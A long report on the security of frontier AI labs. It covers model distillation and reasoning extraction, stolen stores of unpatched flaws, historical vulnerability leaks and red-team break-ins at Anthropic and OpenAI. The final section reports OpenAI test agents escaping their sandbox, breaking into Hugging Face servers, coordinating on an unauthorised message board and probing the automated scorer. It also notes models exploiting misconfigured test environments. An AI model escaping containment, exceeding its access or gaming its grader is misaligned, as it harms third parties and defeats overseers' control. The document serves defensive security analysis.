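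The researchers were more enthusiastic about watermarks, which cannot prevent a theft but may help trace it. The developer hides a label in the weights that records when and where that copy was in use. Adding the label took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it perfectly after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. They did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it. The thief described in their paper would compress the weights heavily and retrain the model on as many as a billion tokens, so it is unclear whether the label would survive.

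All these measures help less if an intruder can get the ordinary permissions of an engineer who works with the weights, and preventing that depends on the company's overall security.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation gives a rival part of what the weights contain without a break-in, but the rival has to collect the model's answers and pay to train on them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the result depends partly on how many answers the rival collects and how much computing power it has for training. Brown and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, write that distilled models usually perform much worse than the originals.

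Distillation, unlike weight theft, is also known to be happening on a large scale. In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* traces some of the exchanges Alibaba harvested into the training of three versions of its Qwen models.

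The most valuable material is the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem. It includes abandoned ideas and corrections, so another model can learn much more from it than from a final answer. Developers usually show customers only a summary, and people trying to copy the model try to get the rest. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

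OpenAI found a similar effort that had begun in early July. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, OpenAI says the operators got the reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking its encryption or compromising a database. OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence.

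Another route became public in October. OpenAI's API has a feature that compresses long conversations into an encrypted form that the customer can't read. Researchers at Xint, a company that uses AI to find software flaws, found that hidden reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol could pass through this feature to older OpenAI models, which would then repeat it in plain text. Mascellino (2026) reports in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* that Xint found the flaw in August and that OpenAI fixed it on 23 October and paid a $6,000 reward. OpenAI had already blocked a related method in August, but that fix did not cover the compression feature. Xint argued that the flaw made large-scale distillation possible, but did not report training a model on what it extracted. Its work shows that training material could leak, but has not yet shown that a model's skill could be copied this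 way.

OpenAI has since made its models' reasoning harder to extract. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises the results in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had classed as Critical, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

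O'Shei thinks hiding the reasoning is a mistake, because customers who run the model as an agent need to see when it is going wrong. Hiding it may also be less effective than OpenAI's figures imply. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained models to reconstruct the missing reasoning from only the question, the answer and, if available, the summary. Other models trained on these reconstructions became substantially better at reasoning. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it.

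It is much less clear how much hacking ability passes to the copy. OpenAI found that models trained on exact reasoning did better at programming and defensive security work than models trained on summaries, but those tasks are only related to building exploits. Anthropic found that distilled models can help with cyberattacks but published no figures. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu turned public records of software flaws into practice challenges and collected a leading American model's solutions to them, so it evidently expects the skill to transfer. No published test compares how many exploits a model can build before and after this kind of training.

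A distilled copy is also limited by the model it learns from. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. The campaigns it describes took most of their material from its Opus models. Opus 4.6 was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits for Firefox, so even a perfect copy of it would fall far short of Mythos.

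## What would a leaked store of unpatched flaws expose?

Someone who steals a developer's findings store gets flaws the model has already found, while a rival that copies the model through its answers still has to use the copy to find flaws. The stolen files are also tiny compared with the model's weights. Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software, so outsiders can estimate the size of at least that part of its store.

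### How many unpatched flaws Anthropic holds

By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws from more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic's own staff had checked 1,752 of these serious candidates. Anthropic reported that 90.6% of those checked were real flaws and 62.4% were real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, the people who look after an open-source program, and they had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them.

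Of the reported flaws, 455 were still open. Adding the 827 unreported ones gives 1,282 serious flaws that Anthropic knew about and that had no known patch. The true number was probably larger, because most of the serious candidates had not been checked. If 62.4% of all 6,202 serious candidates are real and serious, the total is about 3,870, or about 3,800 excluding the patched ones. This estimate could be too high if the reviewers started with the most convincing candidates.

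Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard, updated on 2 November, gives newer totals, but its headline counts cover flaws of every severity, so comparing them with the 1,282 would be misleading. Figures of the same kind are available for May. Coopersmith (2026) copied the original text to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) gives the number confirmed at the time. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the others by addition and subtraction.

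| Flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Confirmed but not reported | 1,259 | 4,147 |
| Total open | 2,758 | 8,605 |

The stock roughly tripled in less than six months, but the November total is probably too high. The 3,225 reports that had no outside review may include false alarms, and the confirmed figure includes flaws that were already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries in the ledger that accompanies the dashboard. Subtracting all of these would still leave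 about 6,500 open flaws. The total may also miss some open flaws, because the ledger marks only 217 flaws as fixed, while the dashboard lists 629.

It is harder to say how many of these are serious. About 5,400 confirmed flaws were open in November, excluding unreviewed reports. The outside firms had rated 1,411 of the 1,868 flaws in the dashboard's severity comparison (76%) as high or critical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, but maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Applying the maintainers' 51.3% and the firms' 76% to the 5,400 open flaws gives between 2,800 and 4,100 serious, confirmed and unpatched flaws. The estimate is crude because both shares come from the flaws that had got furthest through the process, but even the low end is more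 than twice the May figure.

Maintainers patched 532 flaws in the 164 days between the two dates, about three a day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to work through what Anthropic has already sent them. Over the same period, Anthropic's models added about 91 candidates a day. The actual patching rate is somewhat higher because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, but silent fixes would have to be very common to close a gap this large.

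### What the partners hold

By May, partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with defenders, had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws of their own, in addition to those in the open-source figures. One partner, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them serious.

According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own open-source scanning found another 5,500. By October, more than 33,000 of the combined total had a high or critical rating. Anthropic calls this an undercount because it surveyed only some partners, and it expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

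These are totals of flaws found, and nobody has published how many are still open. Partners mostly repair their own code, which is much faster than waiting for volunteers. Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox 150, and companies using a related Anthropic product patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. The partners' 129,000 flaws therefore shouldn't all be counted as unpatched. But if one in twenty were open on a given day, there would be about 6,500, as many as the lower estimate for Anthropic's open-source store.

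Anthropic had to ask partners for their numbers, which suggests that it does not keep a central copy of their findings. If it retains the model's outputs for each customer, it may still have many of those findings.

### What a thief can do with a stolen record

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each open-source record includes the project's name, the version examined, the flaw's location in the code, a technical description, severity ratings and the steps to reproduce the flaw. There may also be a proof of concept (a file or program that demonstrates the flaw), which Anthropic identifies in the record by a fingerprint.

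The least useful thing to steal is a vague report, such as a chat message saying that a certain web server has a memory error, because it gives the thief little more than a place to look. Until recently, an expert with such a hint might have spent weeks looking for the error or given up. A thief with a good vulnerability-finding model can use the same hint to search one part of one program with little effort.

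A test case that reproduces the flaw is much more useful to a thief, who can run it and confirm that the flaw is real if the program crashes. This eliminates most of the false alarms that would otherwise take up much of an amateur's time. Turning a crash into control of the machine is still difficult, and models differ most in their ability to do it. Mythos Preview did it for some Firefox flaws using only the published fixes, so a thief with a comparable model should do at least as well with a full report and a test case.

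Using a working exploit takes almost no further skill. Mythos Preview built one for wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. The exploit forges the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. An attacker who had stolen it before the patch could have set up a fake bank site that looked genuine to the visitor. The number of records with a finished exploit attached is not public. The five chains that Anthropic described in October show that it holds some finished exploits, which are probably the most dangerous files in the store.

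Most of the store consists of unreviewed candidates, about 31,600 of them in November. The share that are real may be well below the 94% found among reviewed findings. Results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have been poor. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automatic scanning service as not being vulnerabilities. They had confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine. But curl has had unusually close scrutiny for years, so other projects probably have more vulnerabilities left to find.

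VulnCheck also argues that the whole danger is exaggerated. It has traced 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, to Anthropic, and knows of attackers exploiting only two, one in Ghost, a publishing system, and one in a small file server made by Rejetto. This is good evidence that most of the flaws are of little interest to criminals, but weaker evidence about the danger of a theft, because attackers usually learn of a catalogued flaw when everybody else does, often with a patch already available. A thief could read thousands of private records and pick the few best ones before anyone had a fix.

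How long a stolen record stays useful also depends on the program it describes. A serious flaw in a browser that updates itself within days is useful only briefly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that operators of industrial control systems and medical devices often install updates only every few months or years, because stopping the equipment is expensive or needs a regulator's approval. A stolen record about such a system would stay useful until the update was installed.

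### Where the records are and who can read them

People outside Anthropic also hold details of unpatched flaws. Each of the six outside firms must receive a candidate flaw before it can reproduce the problem and write the report. By November, maintainers of 680 projects had received reports, an average of about seven per project, and several people may have access to a project's private bug tracker. Some maintainers work for large companies, while others are volunteers who read security reports on a personal laptop.

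The store is spread widely but unevenly. A thief who got into one small project's mailbox would see that project's handful of flaws, while one who got into one of the firms might see a thousand or more, if the firms have divided the 6,376 reviewed findings about equally. Only Anthropic is likely to have everything, including the candidates nobody has checked.

Much of what would matter in a breach is not public, including how many Anthropic employees can open the records, whether exploits are stored with the reports, how long the firms keep their copies after finishing a case, and whether Anthropic deletes anything once a flaw is fixed. The published policy covers when Anthropic tells people about a flaw, but not storage. The figures also cover only Anthropic. A full estimate would need totals from OpenAI and Google, which also have models that find flaws.

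### Earlier leaks of vulnerability records

Software companies and governments have kept secret lists of flaws for decades, and thieves have taken several of them.

In 2013 a hacking group broke into Microsoft's internal bug database, which described critical, unfixed flaws in Windows and other common software. Reuters' *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack in 2013* (2017) revealed the breach four years later, citing five former employees. Little more than a password had protected the database. Microsoft fixed the flaws, probably within months, and checked breaches elsewhere for signs that anyone had used them. It found none, but three of the former employees thought Microsoft had too little data to tell. After the breach, the company separated the database from the rest of its network and required a second login step.

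Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was more open about a similar theft. In September 2015 it announced that an intruder had taken over a privileged account on Bugzilla, its bug tracker, whose owner had reused a password from another site. The intruder had access from at least September 2014, and possibly from a year earlier, and read 185 private entries. Mozilla counted 53 severe vulnerabilities among them. It had already fixed 43 of these in the released browser when the intruder saw them, but the other ten stayed unpatched for between a few days and 335 days. Somebody used one of the ten to steal files from visitors to a Russian news site before Mozilla patched the flaw in August 2015.

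A year of reading gave the intruder ten usable severe flaws and led to one known attack. The yield was low because Mozilla fixed most of its severe flaws quickly, before the intruder read about them. In Anthropic's store, by contrast, maintainers have patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws.

The most damaging case involved finished exploits. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2017, it released EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows file sharing. According to The Washington Post, the NSA had used the flaw for more than five years and told Microsoft about it only after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a fix in March, a month before the exploit became public. In May, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.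 Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 hospital and health trusts and estimated that it led to 19,000 cancelled appointments.

NotPetya, which used the same exploit the following month, is usually said to have cost about $10 billion. The two attacks show that a leaked store can cause large-scale harm. Both came after the patch was released, so warning the software maker in time was not enough to prevent them.

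Microsoft's partner alert programme, MAPP, tells selected security companies about flaws shortly before the fixes come out, so that they can prepare protection for their customers. On 7 July 2025, the day before the public fix, attackers began to exploit two flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, which belongs to the programme, said that Microsoft had sent its last alerts on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and he thought somebody had leaked them. Most of the damage came later that month, when attackers found ways around the first fix. The security company Eye Security counted more than 400 compromised systems.

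Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether details of the flaws had leaked from its programme. No leak has been confirmed, and the attackers could have found the flaws themselves, since a researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a public contest in May. Bloomberg also reported that Microsoft later stopped giving Chinese members of the programme proof-of-concept code and instead sent them a more general description at the same time as the fix. Microsoft evidently considered proof-of-concept code much riskier to share than a written description.

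In August 2025, F5, whose equipment manages and protects traffic for many large organisations, discovered that hackers working for a state had been inside its systems for a long time. They took some of the source code of its main product, BIG-IP, and information about flaws that F5 was still fixing. F5 disclosed the breach in October and released patches for 44 flaws at the same time. It said it knew of no critical undisclosed flaws and no attacks using the flaws exposed in the theft. The US government still gave its agencies a week to install the most important updates.

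The lack of any confirmed attack in two of these five cases, Microsoft in 2013 and F5, is not very reassuring. A careful intelligence agency uses a stolen flaw against a few targets, and the victims may never find out how the intruder got in. Thieves who got only written reports also needed skilled people to turn them into exploits, and those people could work on only a few flaws at a time. A thief with a strong model is much less limited by the need for skilled people.

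### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A leak can do damage even if no file is stolen. PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), PHP's developers shipped emergency fixes on 21 October 2026 for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models.

News of the flaws got out early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes a widespread fear that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had compromised a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

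The fear was reasonable. Researchers had found the flaws with help from commercial models, so anyone who heard that PHP had a critical flaw could use a similar model to search the same public code. Ten years ago, that rumour would have helped only a few specialists. The episode also shows that keeping a flaw secret depends on everyone who has to prepare for the fix, including the people who run the websites.

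The outcome was much better than many expected, possibly because so many sites patched or restricted access within days. However, this was a single flaw, and it had the whole industry's attention. If a thief published several hundred serious flaws at once, neither the maintainers nor the site owners could treat every one as an emergency.

### Findings that a patch cannot quickly cure

All the estimates so far assume that somebody can write a patch and users can install it. For some flaws, patching would take years, so a thief would have much longer to use them.

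In June 2026 a US official told the Associated Press that a Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems during tests that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. The AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) adds that the model identified certain flaws within hours, but that this does not mean it could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had given a more alarming account at a hearing on 11 June, saying that "this tool broke into almost all of our classified systems" and attributing the information to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA.

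The official's account is safer to rely on, because it distinguishes between finding a flaw and breaking in, and Warner was repeating a conversation. Either way, somebody now has a list of weaknesses in classified systems. These systems are usually cut off from the internet, so a criminal could do little with the list, but a foreign intelligence service could do a great deal if it had an agent inside or some other way to reach them. Repairs are probably slow, because changes to classified systems need testing and approval.

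It isn't known who keeps this list. The agencies must have the results for their own systems. Anthropic may also have a copy, depending on where the model ran and whether its staff saw the output. Both the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. A breach of Anthropic would expose nothing about the tests if they used an isolated copy of the model on government machines. But if they went through Anthropic's ordinary service, the company's records could contain some of the government's most sensitive secrets.

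Weaknesses in cryptography are even harder to repair than a flaw in a single program such as a browser, because an encryption method is built into millions of programs and devices that have to switch together. Switching also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. An intelligence agency can store encrypted traffic for years and read it once someone finds a way to break the encryption.

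On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers about lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results, which include a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but expected it to improve. A thief would gain nothing by stealing these results, which are now public, but could gain from anything the model has found since or that Anthropic held back.

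Some discoveries are also unpublished. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency said the lattice results are separate from unpublished findings about cryptography now in use. In the first week of December, those findings led US officials to urge a faster move to new methods, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

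It is unclear who holds the unpublished findings. The American and British governments know enough about them to give advice, so they must have at least some of the details. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a joint statement, dated 2 December, on the transition to post-quantum cryptography (methods designed to resist quantum computers). The company therefore probably knows of the concern, but the statement does not establish that Anthropic made the discoveries. Google DeepMind is another possible source, since its AI agents had found two weaknesses in an old form of RSA encryption by early November. A human cryptographer or a government laboratory could also have made the discoveries.

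Who holds the details matters less to a thief than how many people have seen them. A short note on which method is weak and roughly why might save a rival team months of work, and no fix would soon make the note worthless.

### Making the store smaller

The simplest remedy is to find fewer flaws. A developer could scan a project only when its maintainers are ready to receive the results, and so avoid accumulating 31,600 unchecked candidates. It could also delete old candidates and search again later. Anthropic's thousand runs over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, so repeating a search is affordable, at least for important programs. But searching less would put users at risk, because the flaws would still be in their software. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that the software's makers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which shows that other people find the same flaws.

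Anthropic took a step in this direction in October with OSS Scanner, a free opt-in service that sends the model's findings straight to maintainers without human review. The reports no longer wait in Anthropic's queue, but maintainers now have to check them. By then Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for them in bulk, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The November total is lower because Anthropic found many duplicate reports and stopped counting them. With the store spread across hundreds of volunteers, its safety also depends on how well they protect their accounts.

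Deleting records after the fix is easier to recommend, because neither the developer nor the outside firm has much need for an exploit once nearly all users have installed the patch. The Mozilla case suggests that deletion would have only a modest effect, since most of what the intruder read was already harmless. It would help more with software that users are slow to update, where an old exploit may still work on thousands of machines years later. But researchers would lose examples they could use to study what models can do and to test new models.

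Splitting the records would limit what an attacker could see with one stolen password. A developer could store exploits and reports separately, with different permissions, and give each outside firm only the cases it is working on. Microsoft's change to its partner programme follows the same reasoning. But a firm needs the test case to confirm a flaw, so withholding too much would slow human review, which is already the slowest part of the process.

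A developer that wants credit for a discovery can publish a hash, as Anthropic did with its first Mythos results. A hash is a short string calculated from a document, and changing one letter of the document changes the hash completely. Anthropic's ledger contains 7,349 such entries. Until the maintainer has received the report, the public sees only the hash and a date. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the text is the same.

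This removes a reason for revealing details early, but it doesn't make the store smaller. Anthropic has to keep the exact document, because the hash proves nothing without it. But the document contains only a fingerprint of the proof-of-concept file, so Anthropic could in principle delete that file, which a thief would most want, and still prove the rest of its claim to the discovery.

Anthropic has adopted faster reporting of flaws more fully than any other remedy. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) cuts the time maintainers have before publication from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. The new deadlines apply to reports sent from 1 January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that different models increasingly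 find the same flaws, so it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for three months.

The change affects only the flaws that Anthropic reports, because the deadline runs from the date of the report. The roughly 4,100 confirmed but unreported flaws have no deadline, and neither do the unreviewed candidates. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to notify maintainers as soon as possible but gives no number of days. Some serious flaws also remain unpublished more than 90 days after Anthropic reported them, and Anthropic is giving their maintainers 30 more days.

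A flaw can also leave the secret store because its disclosure deadline passes and it is published. This does little harm if the maintainer has finished the patch, but otherwise every attacker learns what previously only a thief could have known. Anthropic allows a 14-day extension to a maintainer who is making progress, and it will agree a separate schedule for flaws in critical infrastructure or technical standards, which nobody can repair in a month. Those exceptions are sensible, but they keep the flaws that are most valuable and slowest to fix in the store the longest.

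The main argument against speed comes from the maintainers. Several told Anthropic in the spring that they had far too little time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they could design proper patches. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Many maintainers are unpaid, and they were already handling large numbers of worthless reports from other people's AI tools. A hurried patch can also fail to fix the flaw or create a new one. Attackers got around Microsoft's first SharePoint fix within days.

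Anthropic tries to help maintainers by suggesting a patch where it can, agreeing on a pace before it sends a project many reports, and offering free use of its models. But Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, although partners had found many flaws.

If a maintainer can handle five reports a month and the model finds fifty flaws, the other forty-five must wait either at Anthropic, where one intruder could take them all, or in the maintainer's inbox, where they are no closer to being fixed. Paying more people to write and test patches would reduce both backlogs. This is slower and more expensive than changing a disclosure deadline, but it is the only one of these measures that removes the flaws.

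## How well protected are the developers' own systems?

A thief who wants the weights, the findings store or an unrestricted login can start by attacking the company that keeps them. In September and October 2026, two security firms tested OpenAI and Anthropic this way, using AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools. Both firms got in, but neither has reported reaching any weights.

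### The Cathedral test at Anthropic

On 26 October The Washington Post reported that agents from the startup Cathedral had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. The Post had reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, and most public information about the case comes from that draft and Anthropic's reply. The fullest retelling is in Chinese, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), and there is a shorter one in English, Chowdhary (2026), *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*.

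Cathedral worked under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers test the company's systems and report what they find. By Anthropic's account, Cathedral first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software and failed. It then turned to commercial products that Anthropic and many other companies use for administration and sales. The 12 hours probably cover only this second stage, since the first took several days. Cathedral told the products' makers about the flaws but has not named them publicly.

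Cathedral's draft lists meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached limited parts of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It said these parts held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. According to Anthropic, Cathedral did not reach customers' messages to Claude, Claude's answers, or the code or weights of Anthropic's AI systems.

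The two companies also disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral argues in its draft that flaws in ordinary business software are enough to endanger the most advanced companies, and urges American firms to treat the case as a warning. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security.

The only account of whether Anthropic detected the breach comes from Anthropic itself. "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us," a spokesperson told the Post, adding that Anthropic cut off the access the same day (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). It is reassuring that the monitoring worked at all, but "some" implies that it missed the rest. The statement also leaves out how long Cathedral had been inside before the first alert, which matters because a thief could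 have copied the meeting transcripts in minutes.

Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules and of not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Both could be true, since Cathedral could have taken very little data and still left some of its tests out of the report. If Anthropic is right, Cathedral's list of what it reached may be incomplete, and Anthropic would have to work out the rest from its own records.

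Everyone quoted has some interest in how the case is seen. Cathedral sells AI security tools, has raised $160 million from investors, and has contracts with three federal agencies. People familiar with the matter told the Post that Cathedral had tried to get into Anthropic to draw attention to AI developers' security problems. Anthropic has an obvious reason to play the case down. An unnamed Trump administration official was shocked by how quickly Cathedral got in and worried that foreign competitors were close behind, but the administration had clashed with Anthropic earlier in the year over military and surveillance uses of its models.

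Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. In his view, connecting outside applications to a company's systems is risky for everybody, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

Anthropic closed the access routes, told federal officials, and turned off the affected products until their makers confirmed a fix. It has found no evidence that anyone else used the same flaws.

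### What an intruder could do next

If Anthropic's statement is accurate, an intruder with the same access could not have copied the weights. Most immediately, the intruder would have gained inside knowledge to use in a later attack, such as who approves access to an unreleased model. Salary records could help a foreign agency choose an employee to bribe, or write a convincing job offer. The partner contacts would help someone pose as Anthropic and ask a bank or software maker for its login.

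It is unclear whether the Slack messages that Cathedral could read contained passwords or details of unfixed flaws, which would have been more dangerous.

The danger depends on which IT systems were involved. A list of repair requests would help an intruder only a little. A system that resets passwords or manages employees' laptops could let an intruder take over staff accounts, perhaps eventually including that of an engineer who works with the model's weights. Anthropic's description of a "limited set" of systems could refer to either kind.

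An intruder with a staff account would still need permission to enter the research machines and a way to get data out of them. Cathedral's test provides little evidence about either barrier. The failed attempts on Anthropic's own software are mildly encouraging, but Anthropic reported them itself, and they lasted only a few days, while an intelligence agency could keep trying for much longer.

### Staff accounts and an alleged insider at OpenAI

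A month before the Cathedral report, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI's systems with help from Claude Opus 5. They combined two flaws to take over several employees' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and then reached an internal code repository, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026). The researchers told CBS News that the break-in took them less than 72 hours (*AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, 2026).

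The researchers, like Cathedral, were taking part in a bug-hunting programme (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). The repository was on GitHub, according to the headline of Deutscher (2026), *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*.

This intrusion went further than Cathedral's in that it reached source code. A thief could use their own model to search that code for flaws, or look in it for passwords. If the code included the programs that run OpenAI's models, it would also give the thief one of the things needed to use stolen weights. How much the code would have helped a thief depends on what was in the repository.

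A breach can come from an employee, who doesn't need to break in. On 30 September OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI later arrested an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. According to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026), OpenAI calls the device sophisticated and says it has evidence that the engineer planned to place others around the building. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

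The case is still an allegation, and the complaint does not explain what the engineer might have wanted to do with the recordings. But it shows a way to collect information that network defences don't cover. The conference room had no security camera when the device was installed, and nobody found it for a few days.

### Anthropic's hardening since April 2026

By the time Cathedral got in, Anthropic had spent months strengthening its defences. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) explains that Mythos was now good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Employees were also running so many autonomous agents that the usual ways of controlling and monitoring access were no longer suitable, and the company was adding new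 infrastructure very quickly.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and the product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

One result is that fewer people and programs have standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. An account with standing access can open a system at any time, so anyone who steals the account can too. Without standing access, the thief typically has to request permission first, which gives somebody a chance to notice. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts had standing access before or after the change.

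Anthropic also set its clusters of computers to block all outbound traffic by default. An intruder on one of these computers has to find a connection that Anthropic allows before sending files to an outside address. This makes it much harder to steal the weights, but only slightly harder to steal a short description of an unfixed flaw.

Anthropic now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. In many company networks, programs accept any request from inside the network, so an intruder who takes over one unimportant machine can send requests to more important ones. Identity checks make it harder to spread this way, although an intruder who takes over a trusted service can still do whatever that service is allowed to do. Anthropic also retired old configurations and shared services, tightened the isolated environments its software runs in, and expanded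 its monitoring of individual machines.

All of these changes concern Anthropic's own infrastructure, whereas Cathedral got in through commercial business software. The hardening may therefore have worked well where Anthropic applied it, but the case suggests that Anthropic left an important gap. 凤凰网 reports that an employee who resigned publicly in September had criticised the company for relying on conventional commercial software.

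Anthropic itself says the effort also failed to cover its security tests of models, especially those run by outside organisations. Before July, it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since built a classifier that looks for a model trying to escape its environment, blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found several misconfigured environments that models had made use of. It says none of these cases led to a break-in elsewhere.

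### OpenAI's agents as intruders

A developer's own models may also break into its systems. A vulnerability-finding model has the necessary skills, and during testing it runs on the developer's machines, often with its safeguards off. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes agents taking a test of their ability to exploit software. Most of the activity came from an experimental research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Their test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they got out through a shared internal service. They then used login details accidentally exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to look for material related to the test.

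Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private test data. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and internal messaging. They went from one server to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

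The agents stored some of the stolen material in public places where a stranger could have found it, including repositories on Hugging Face itself, though they had encrypted at least some of it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Ordinary thieves would have looked for different files, but they could have used the same security gaps.

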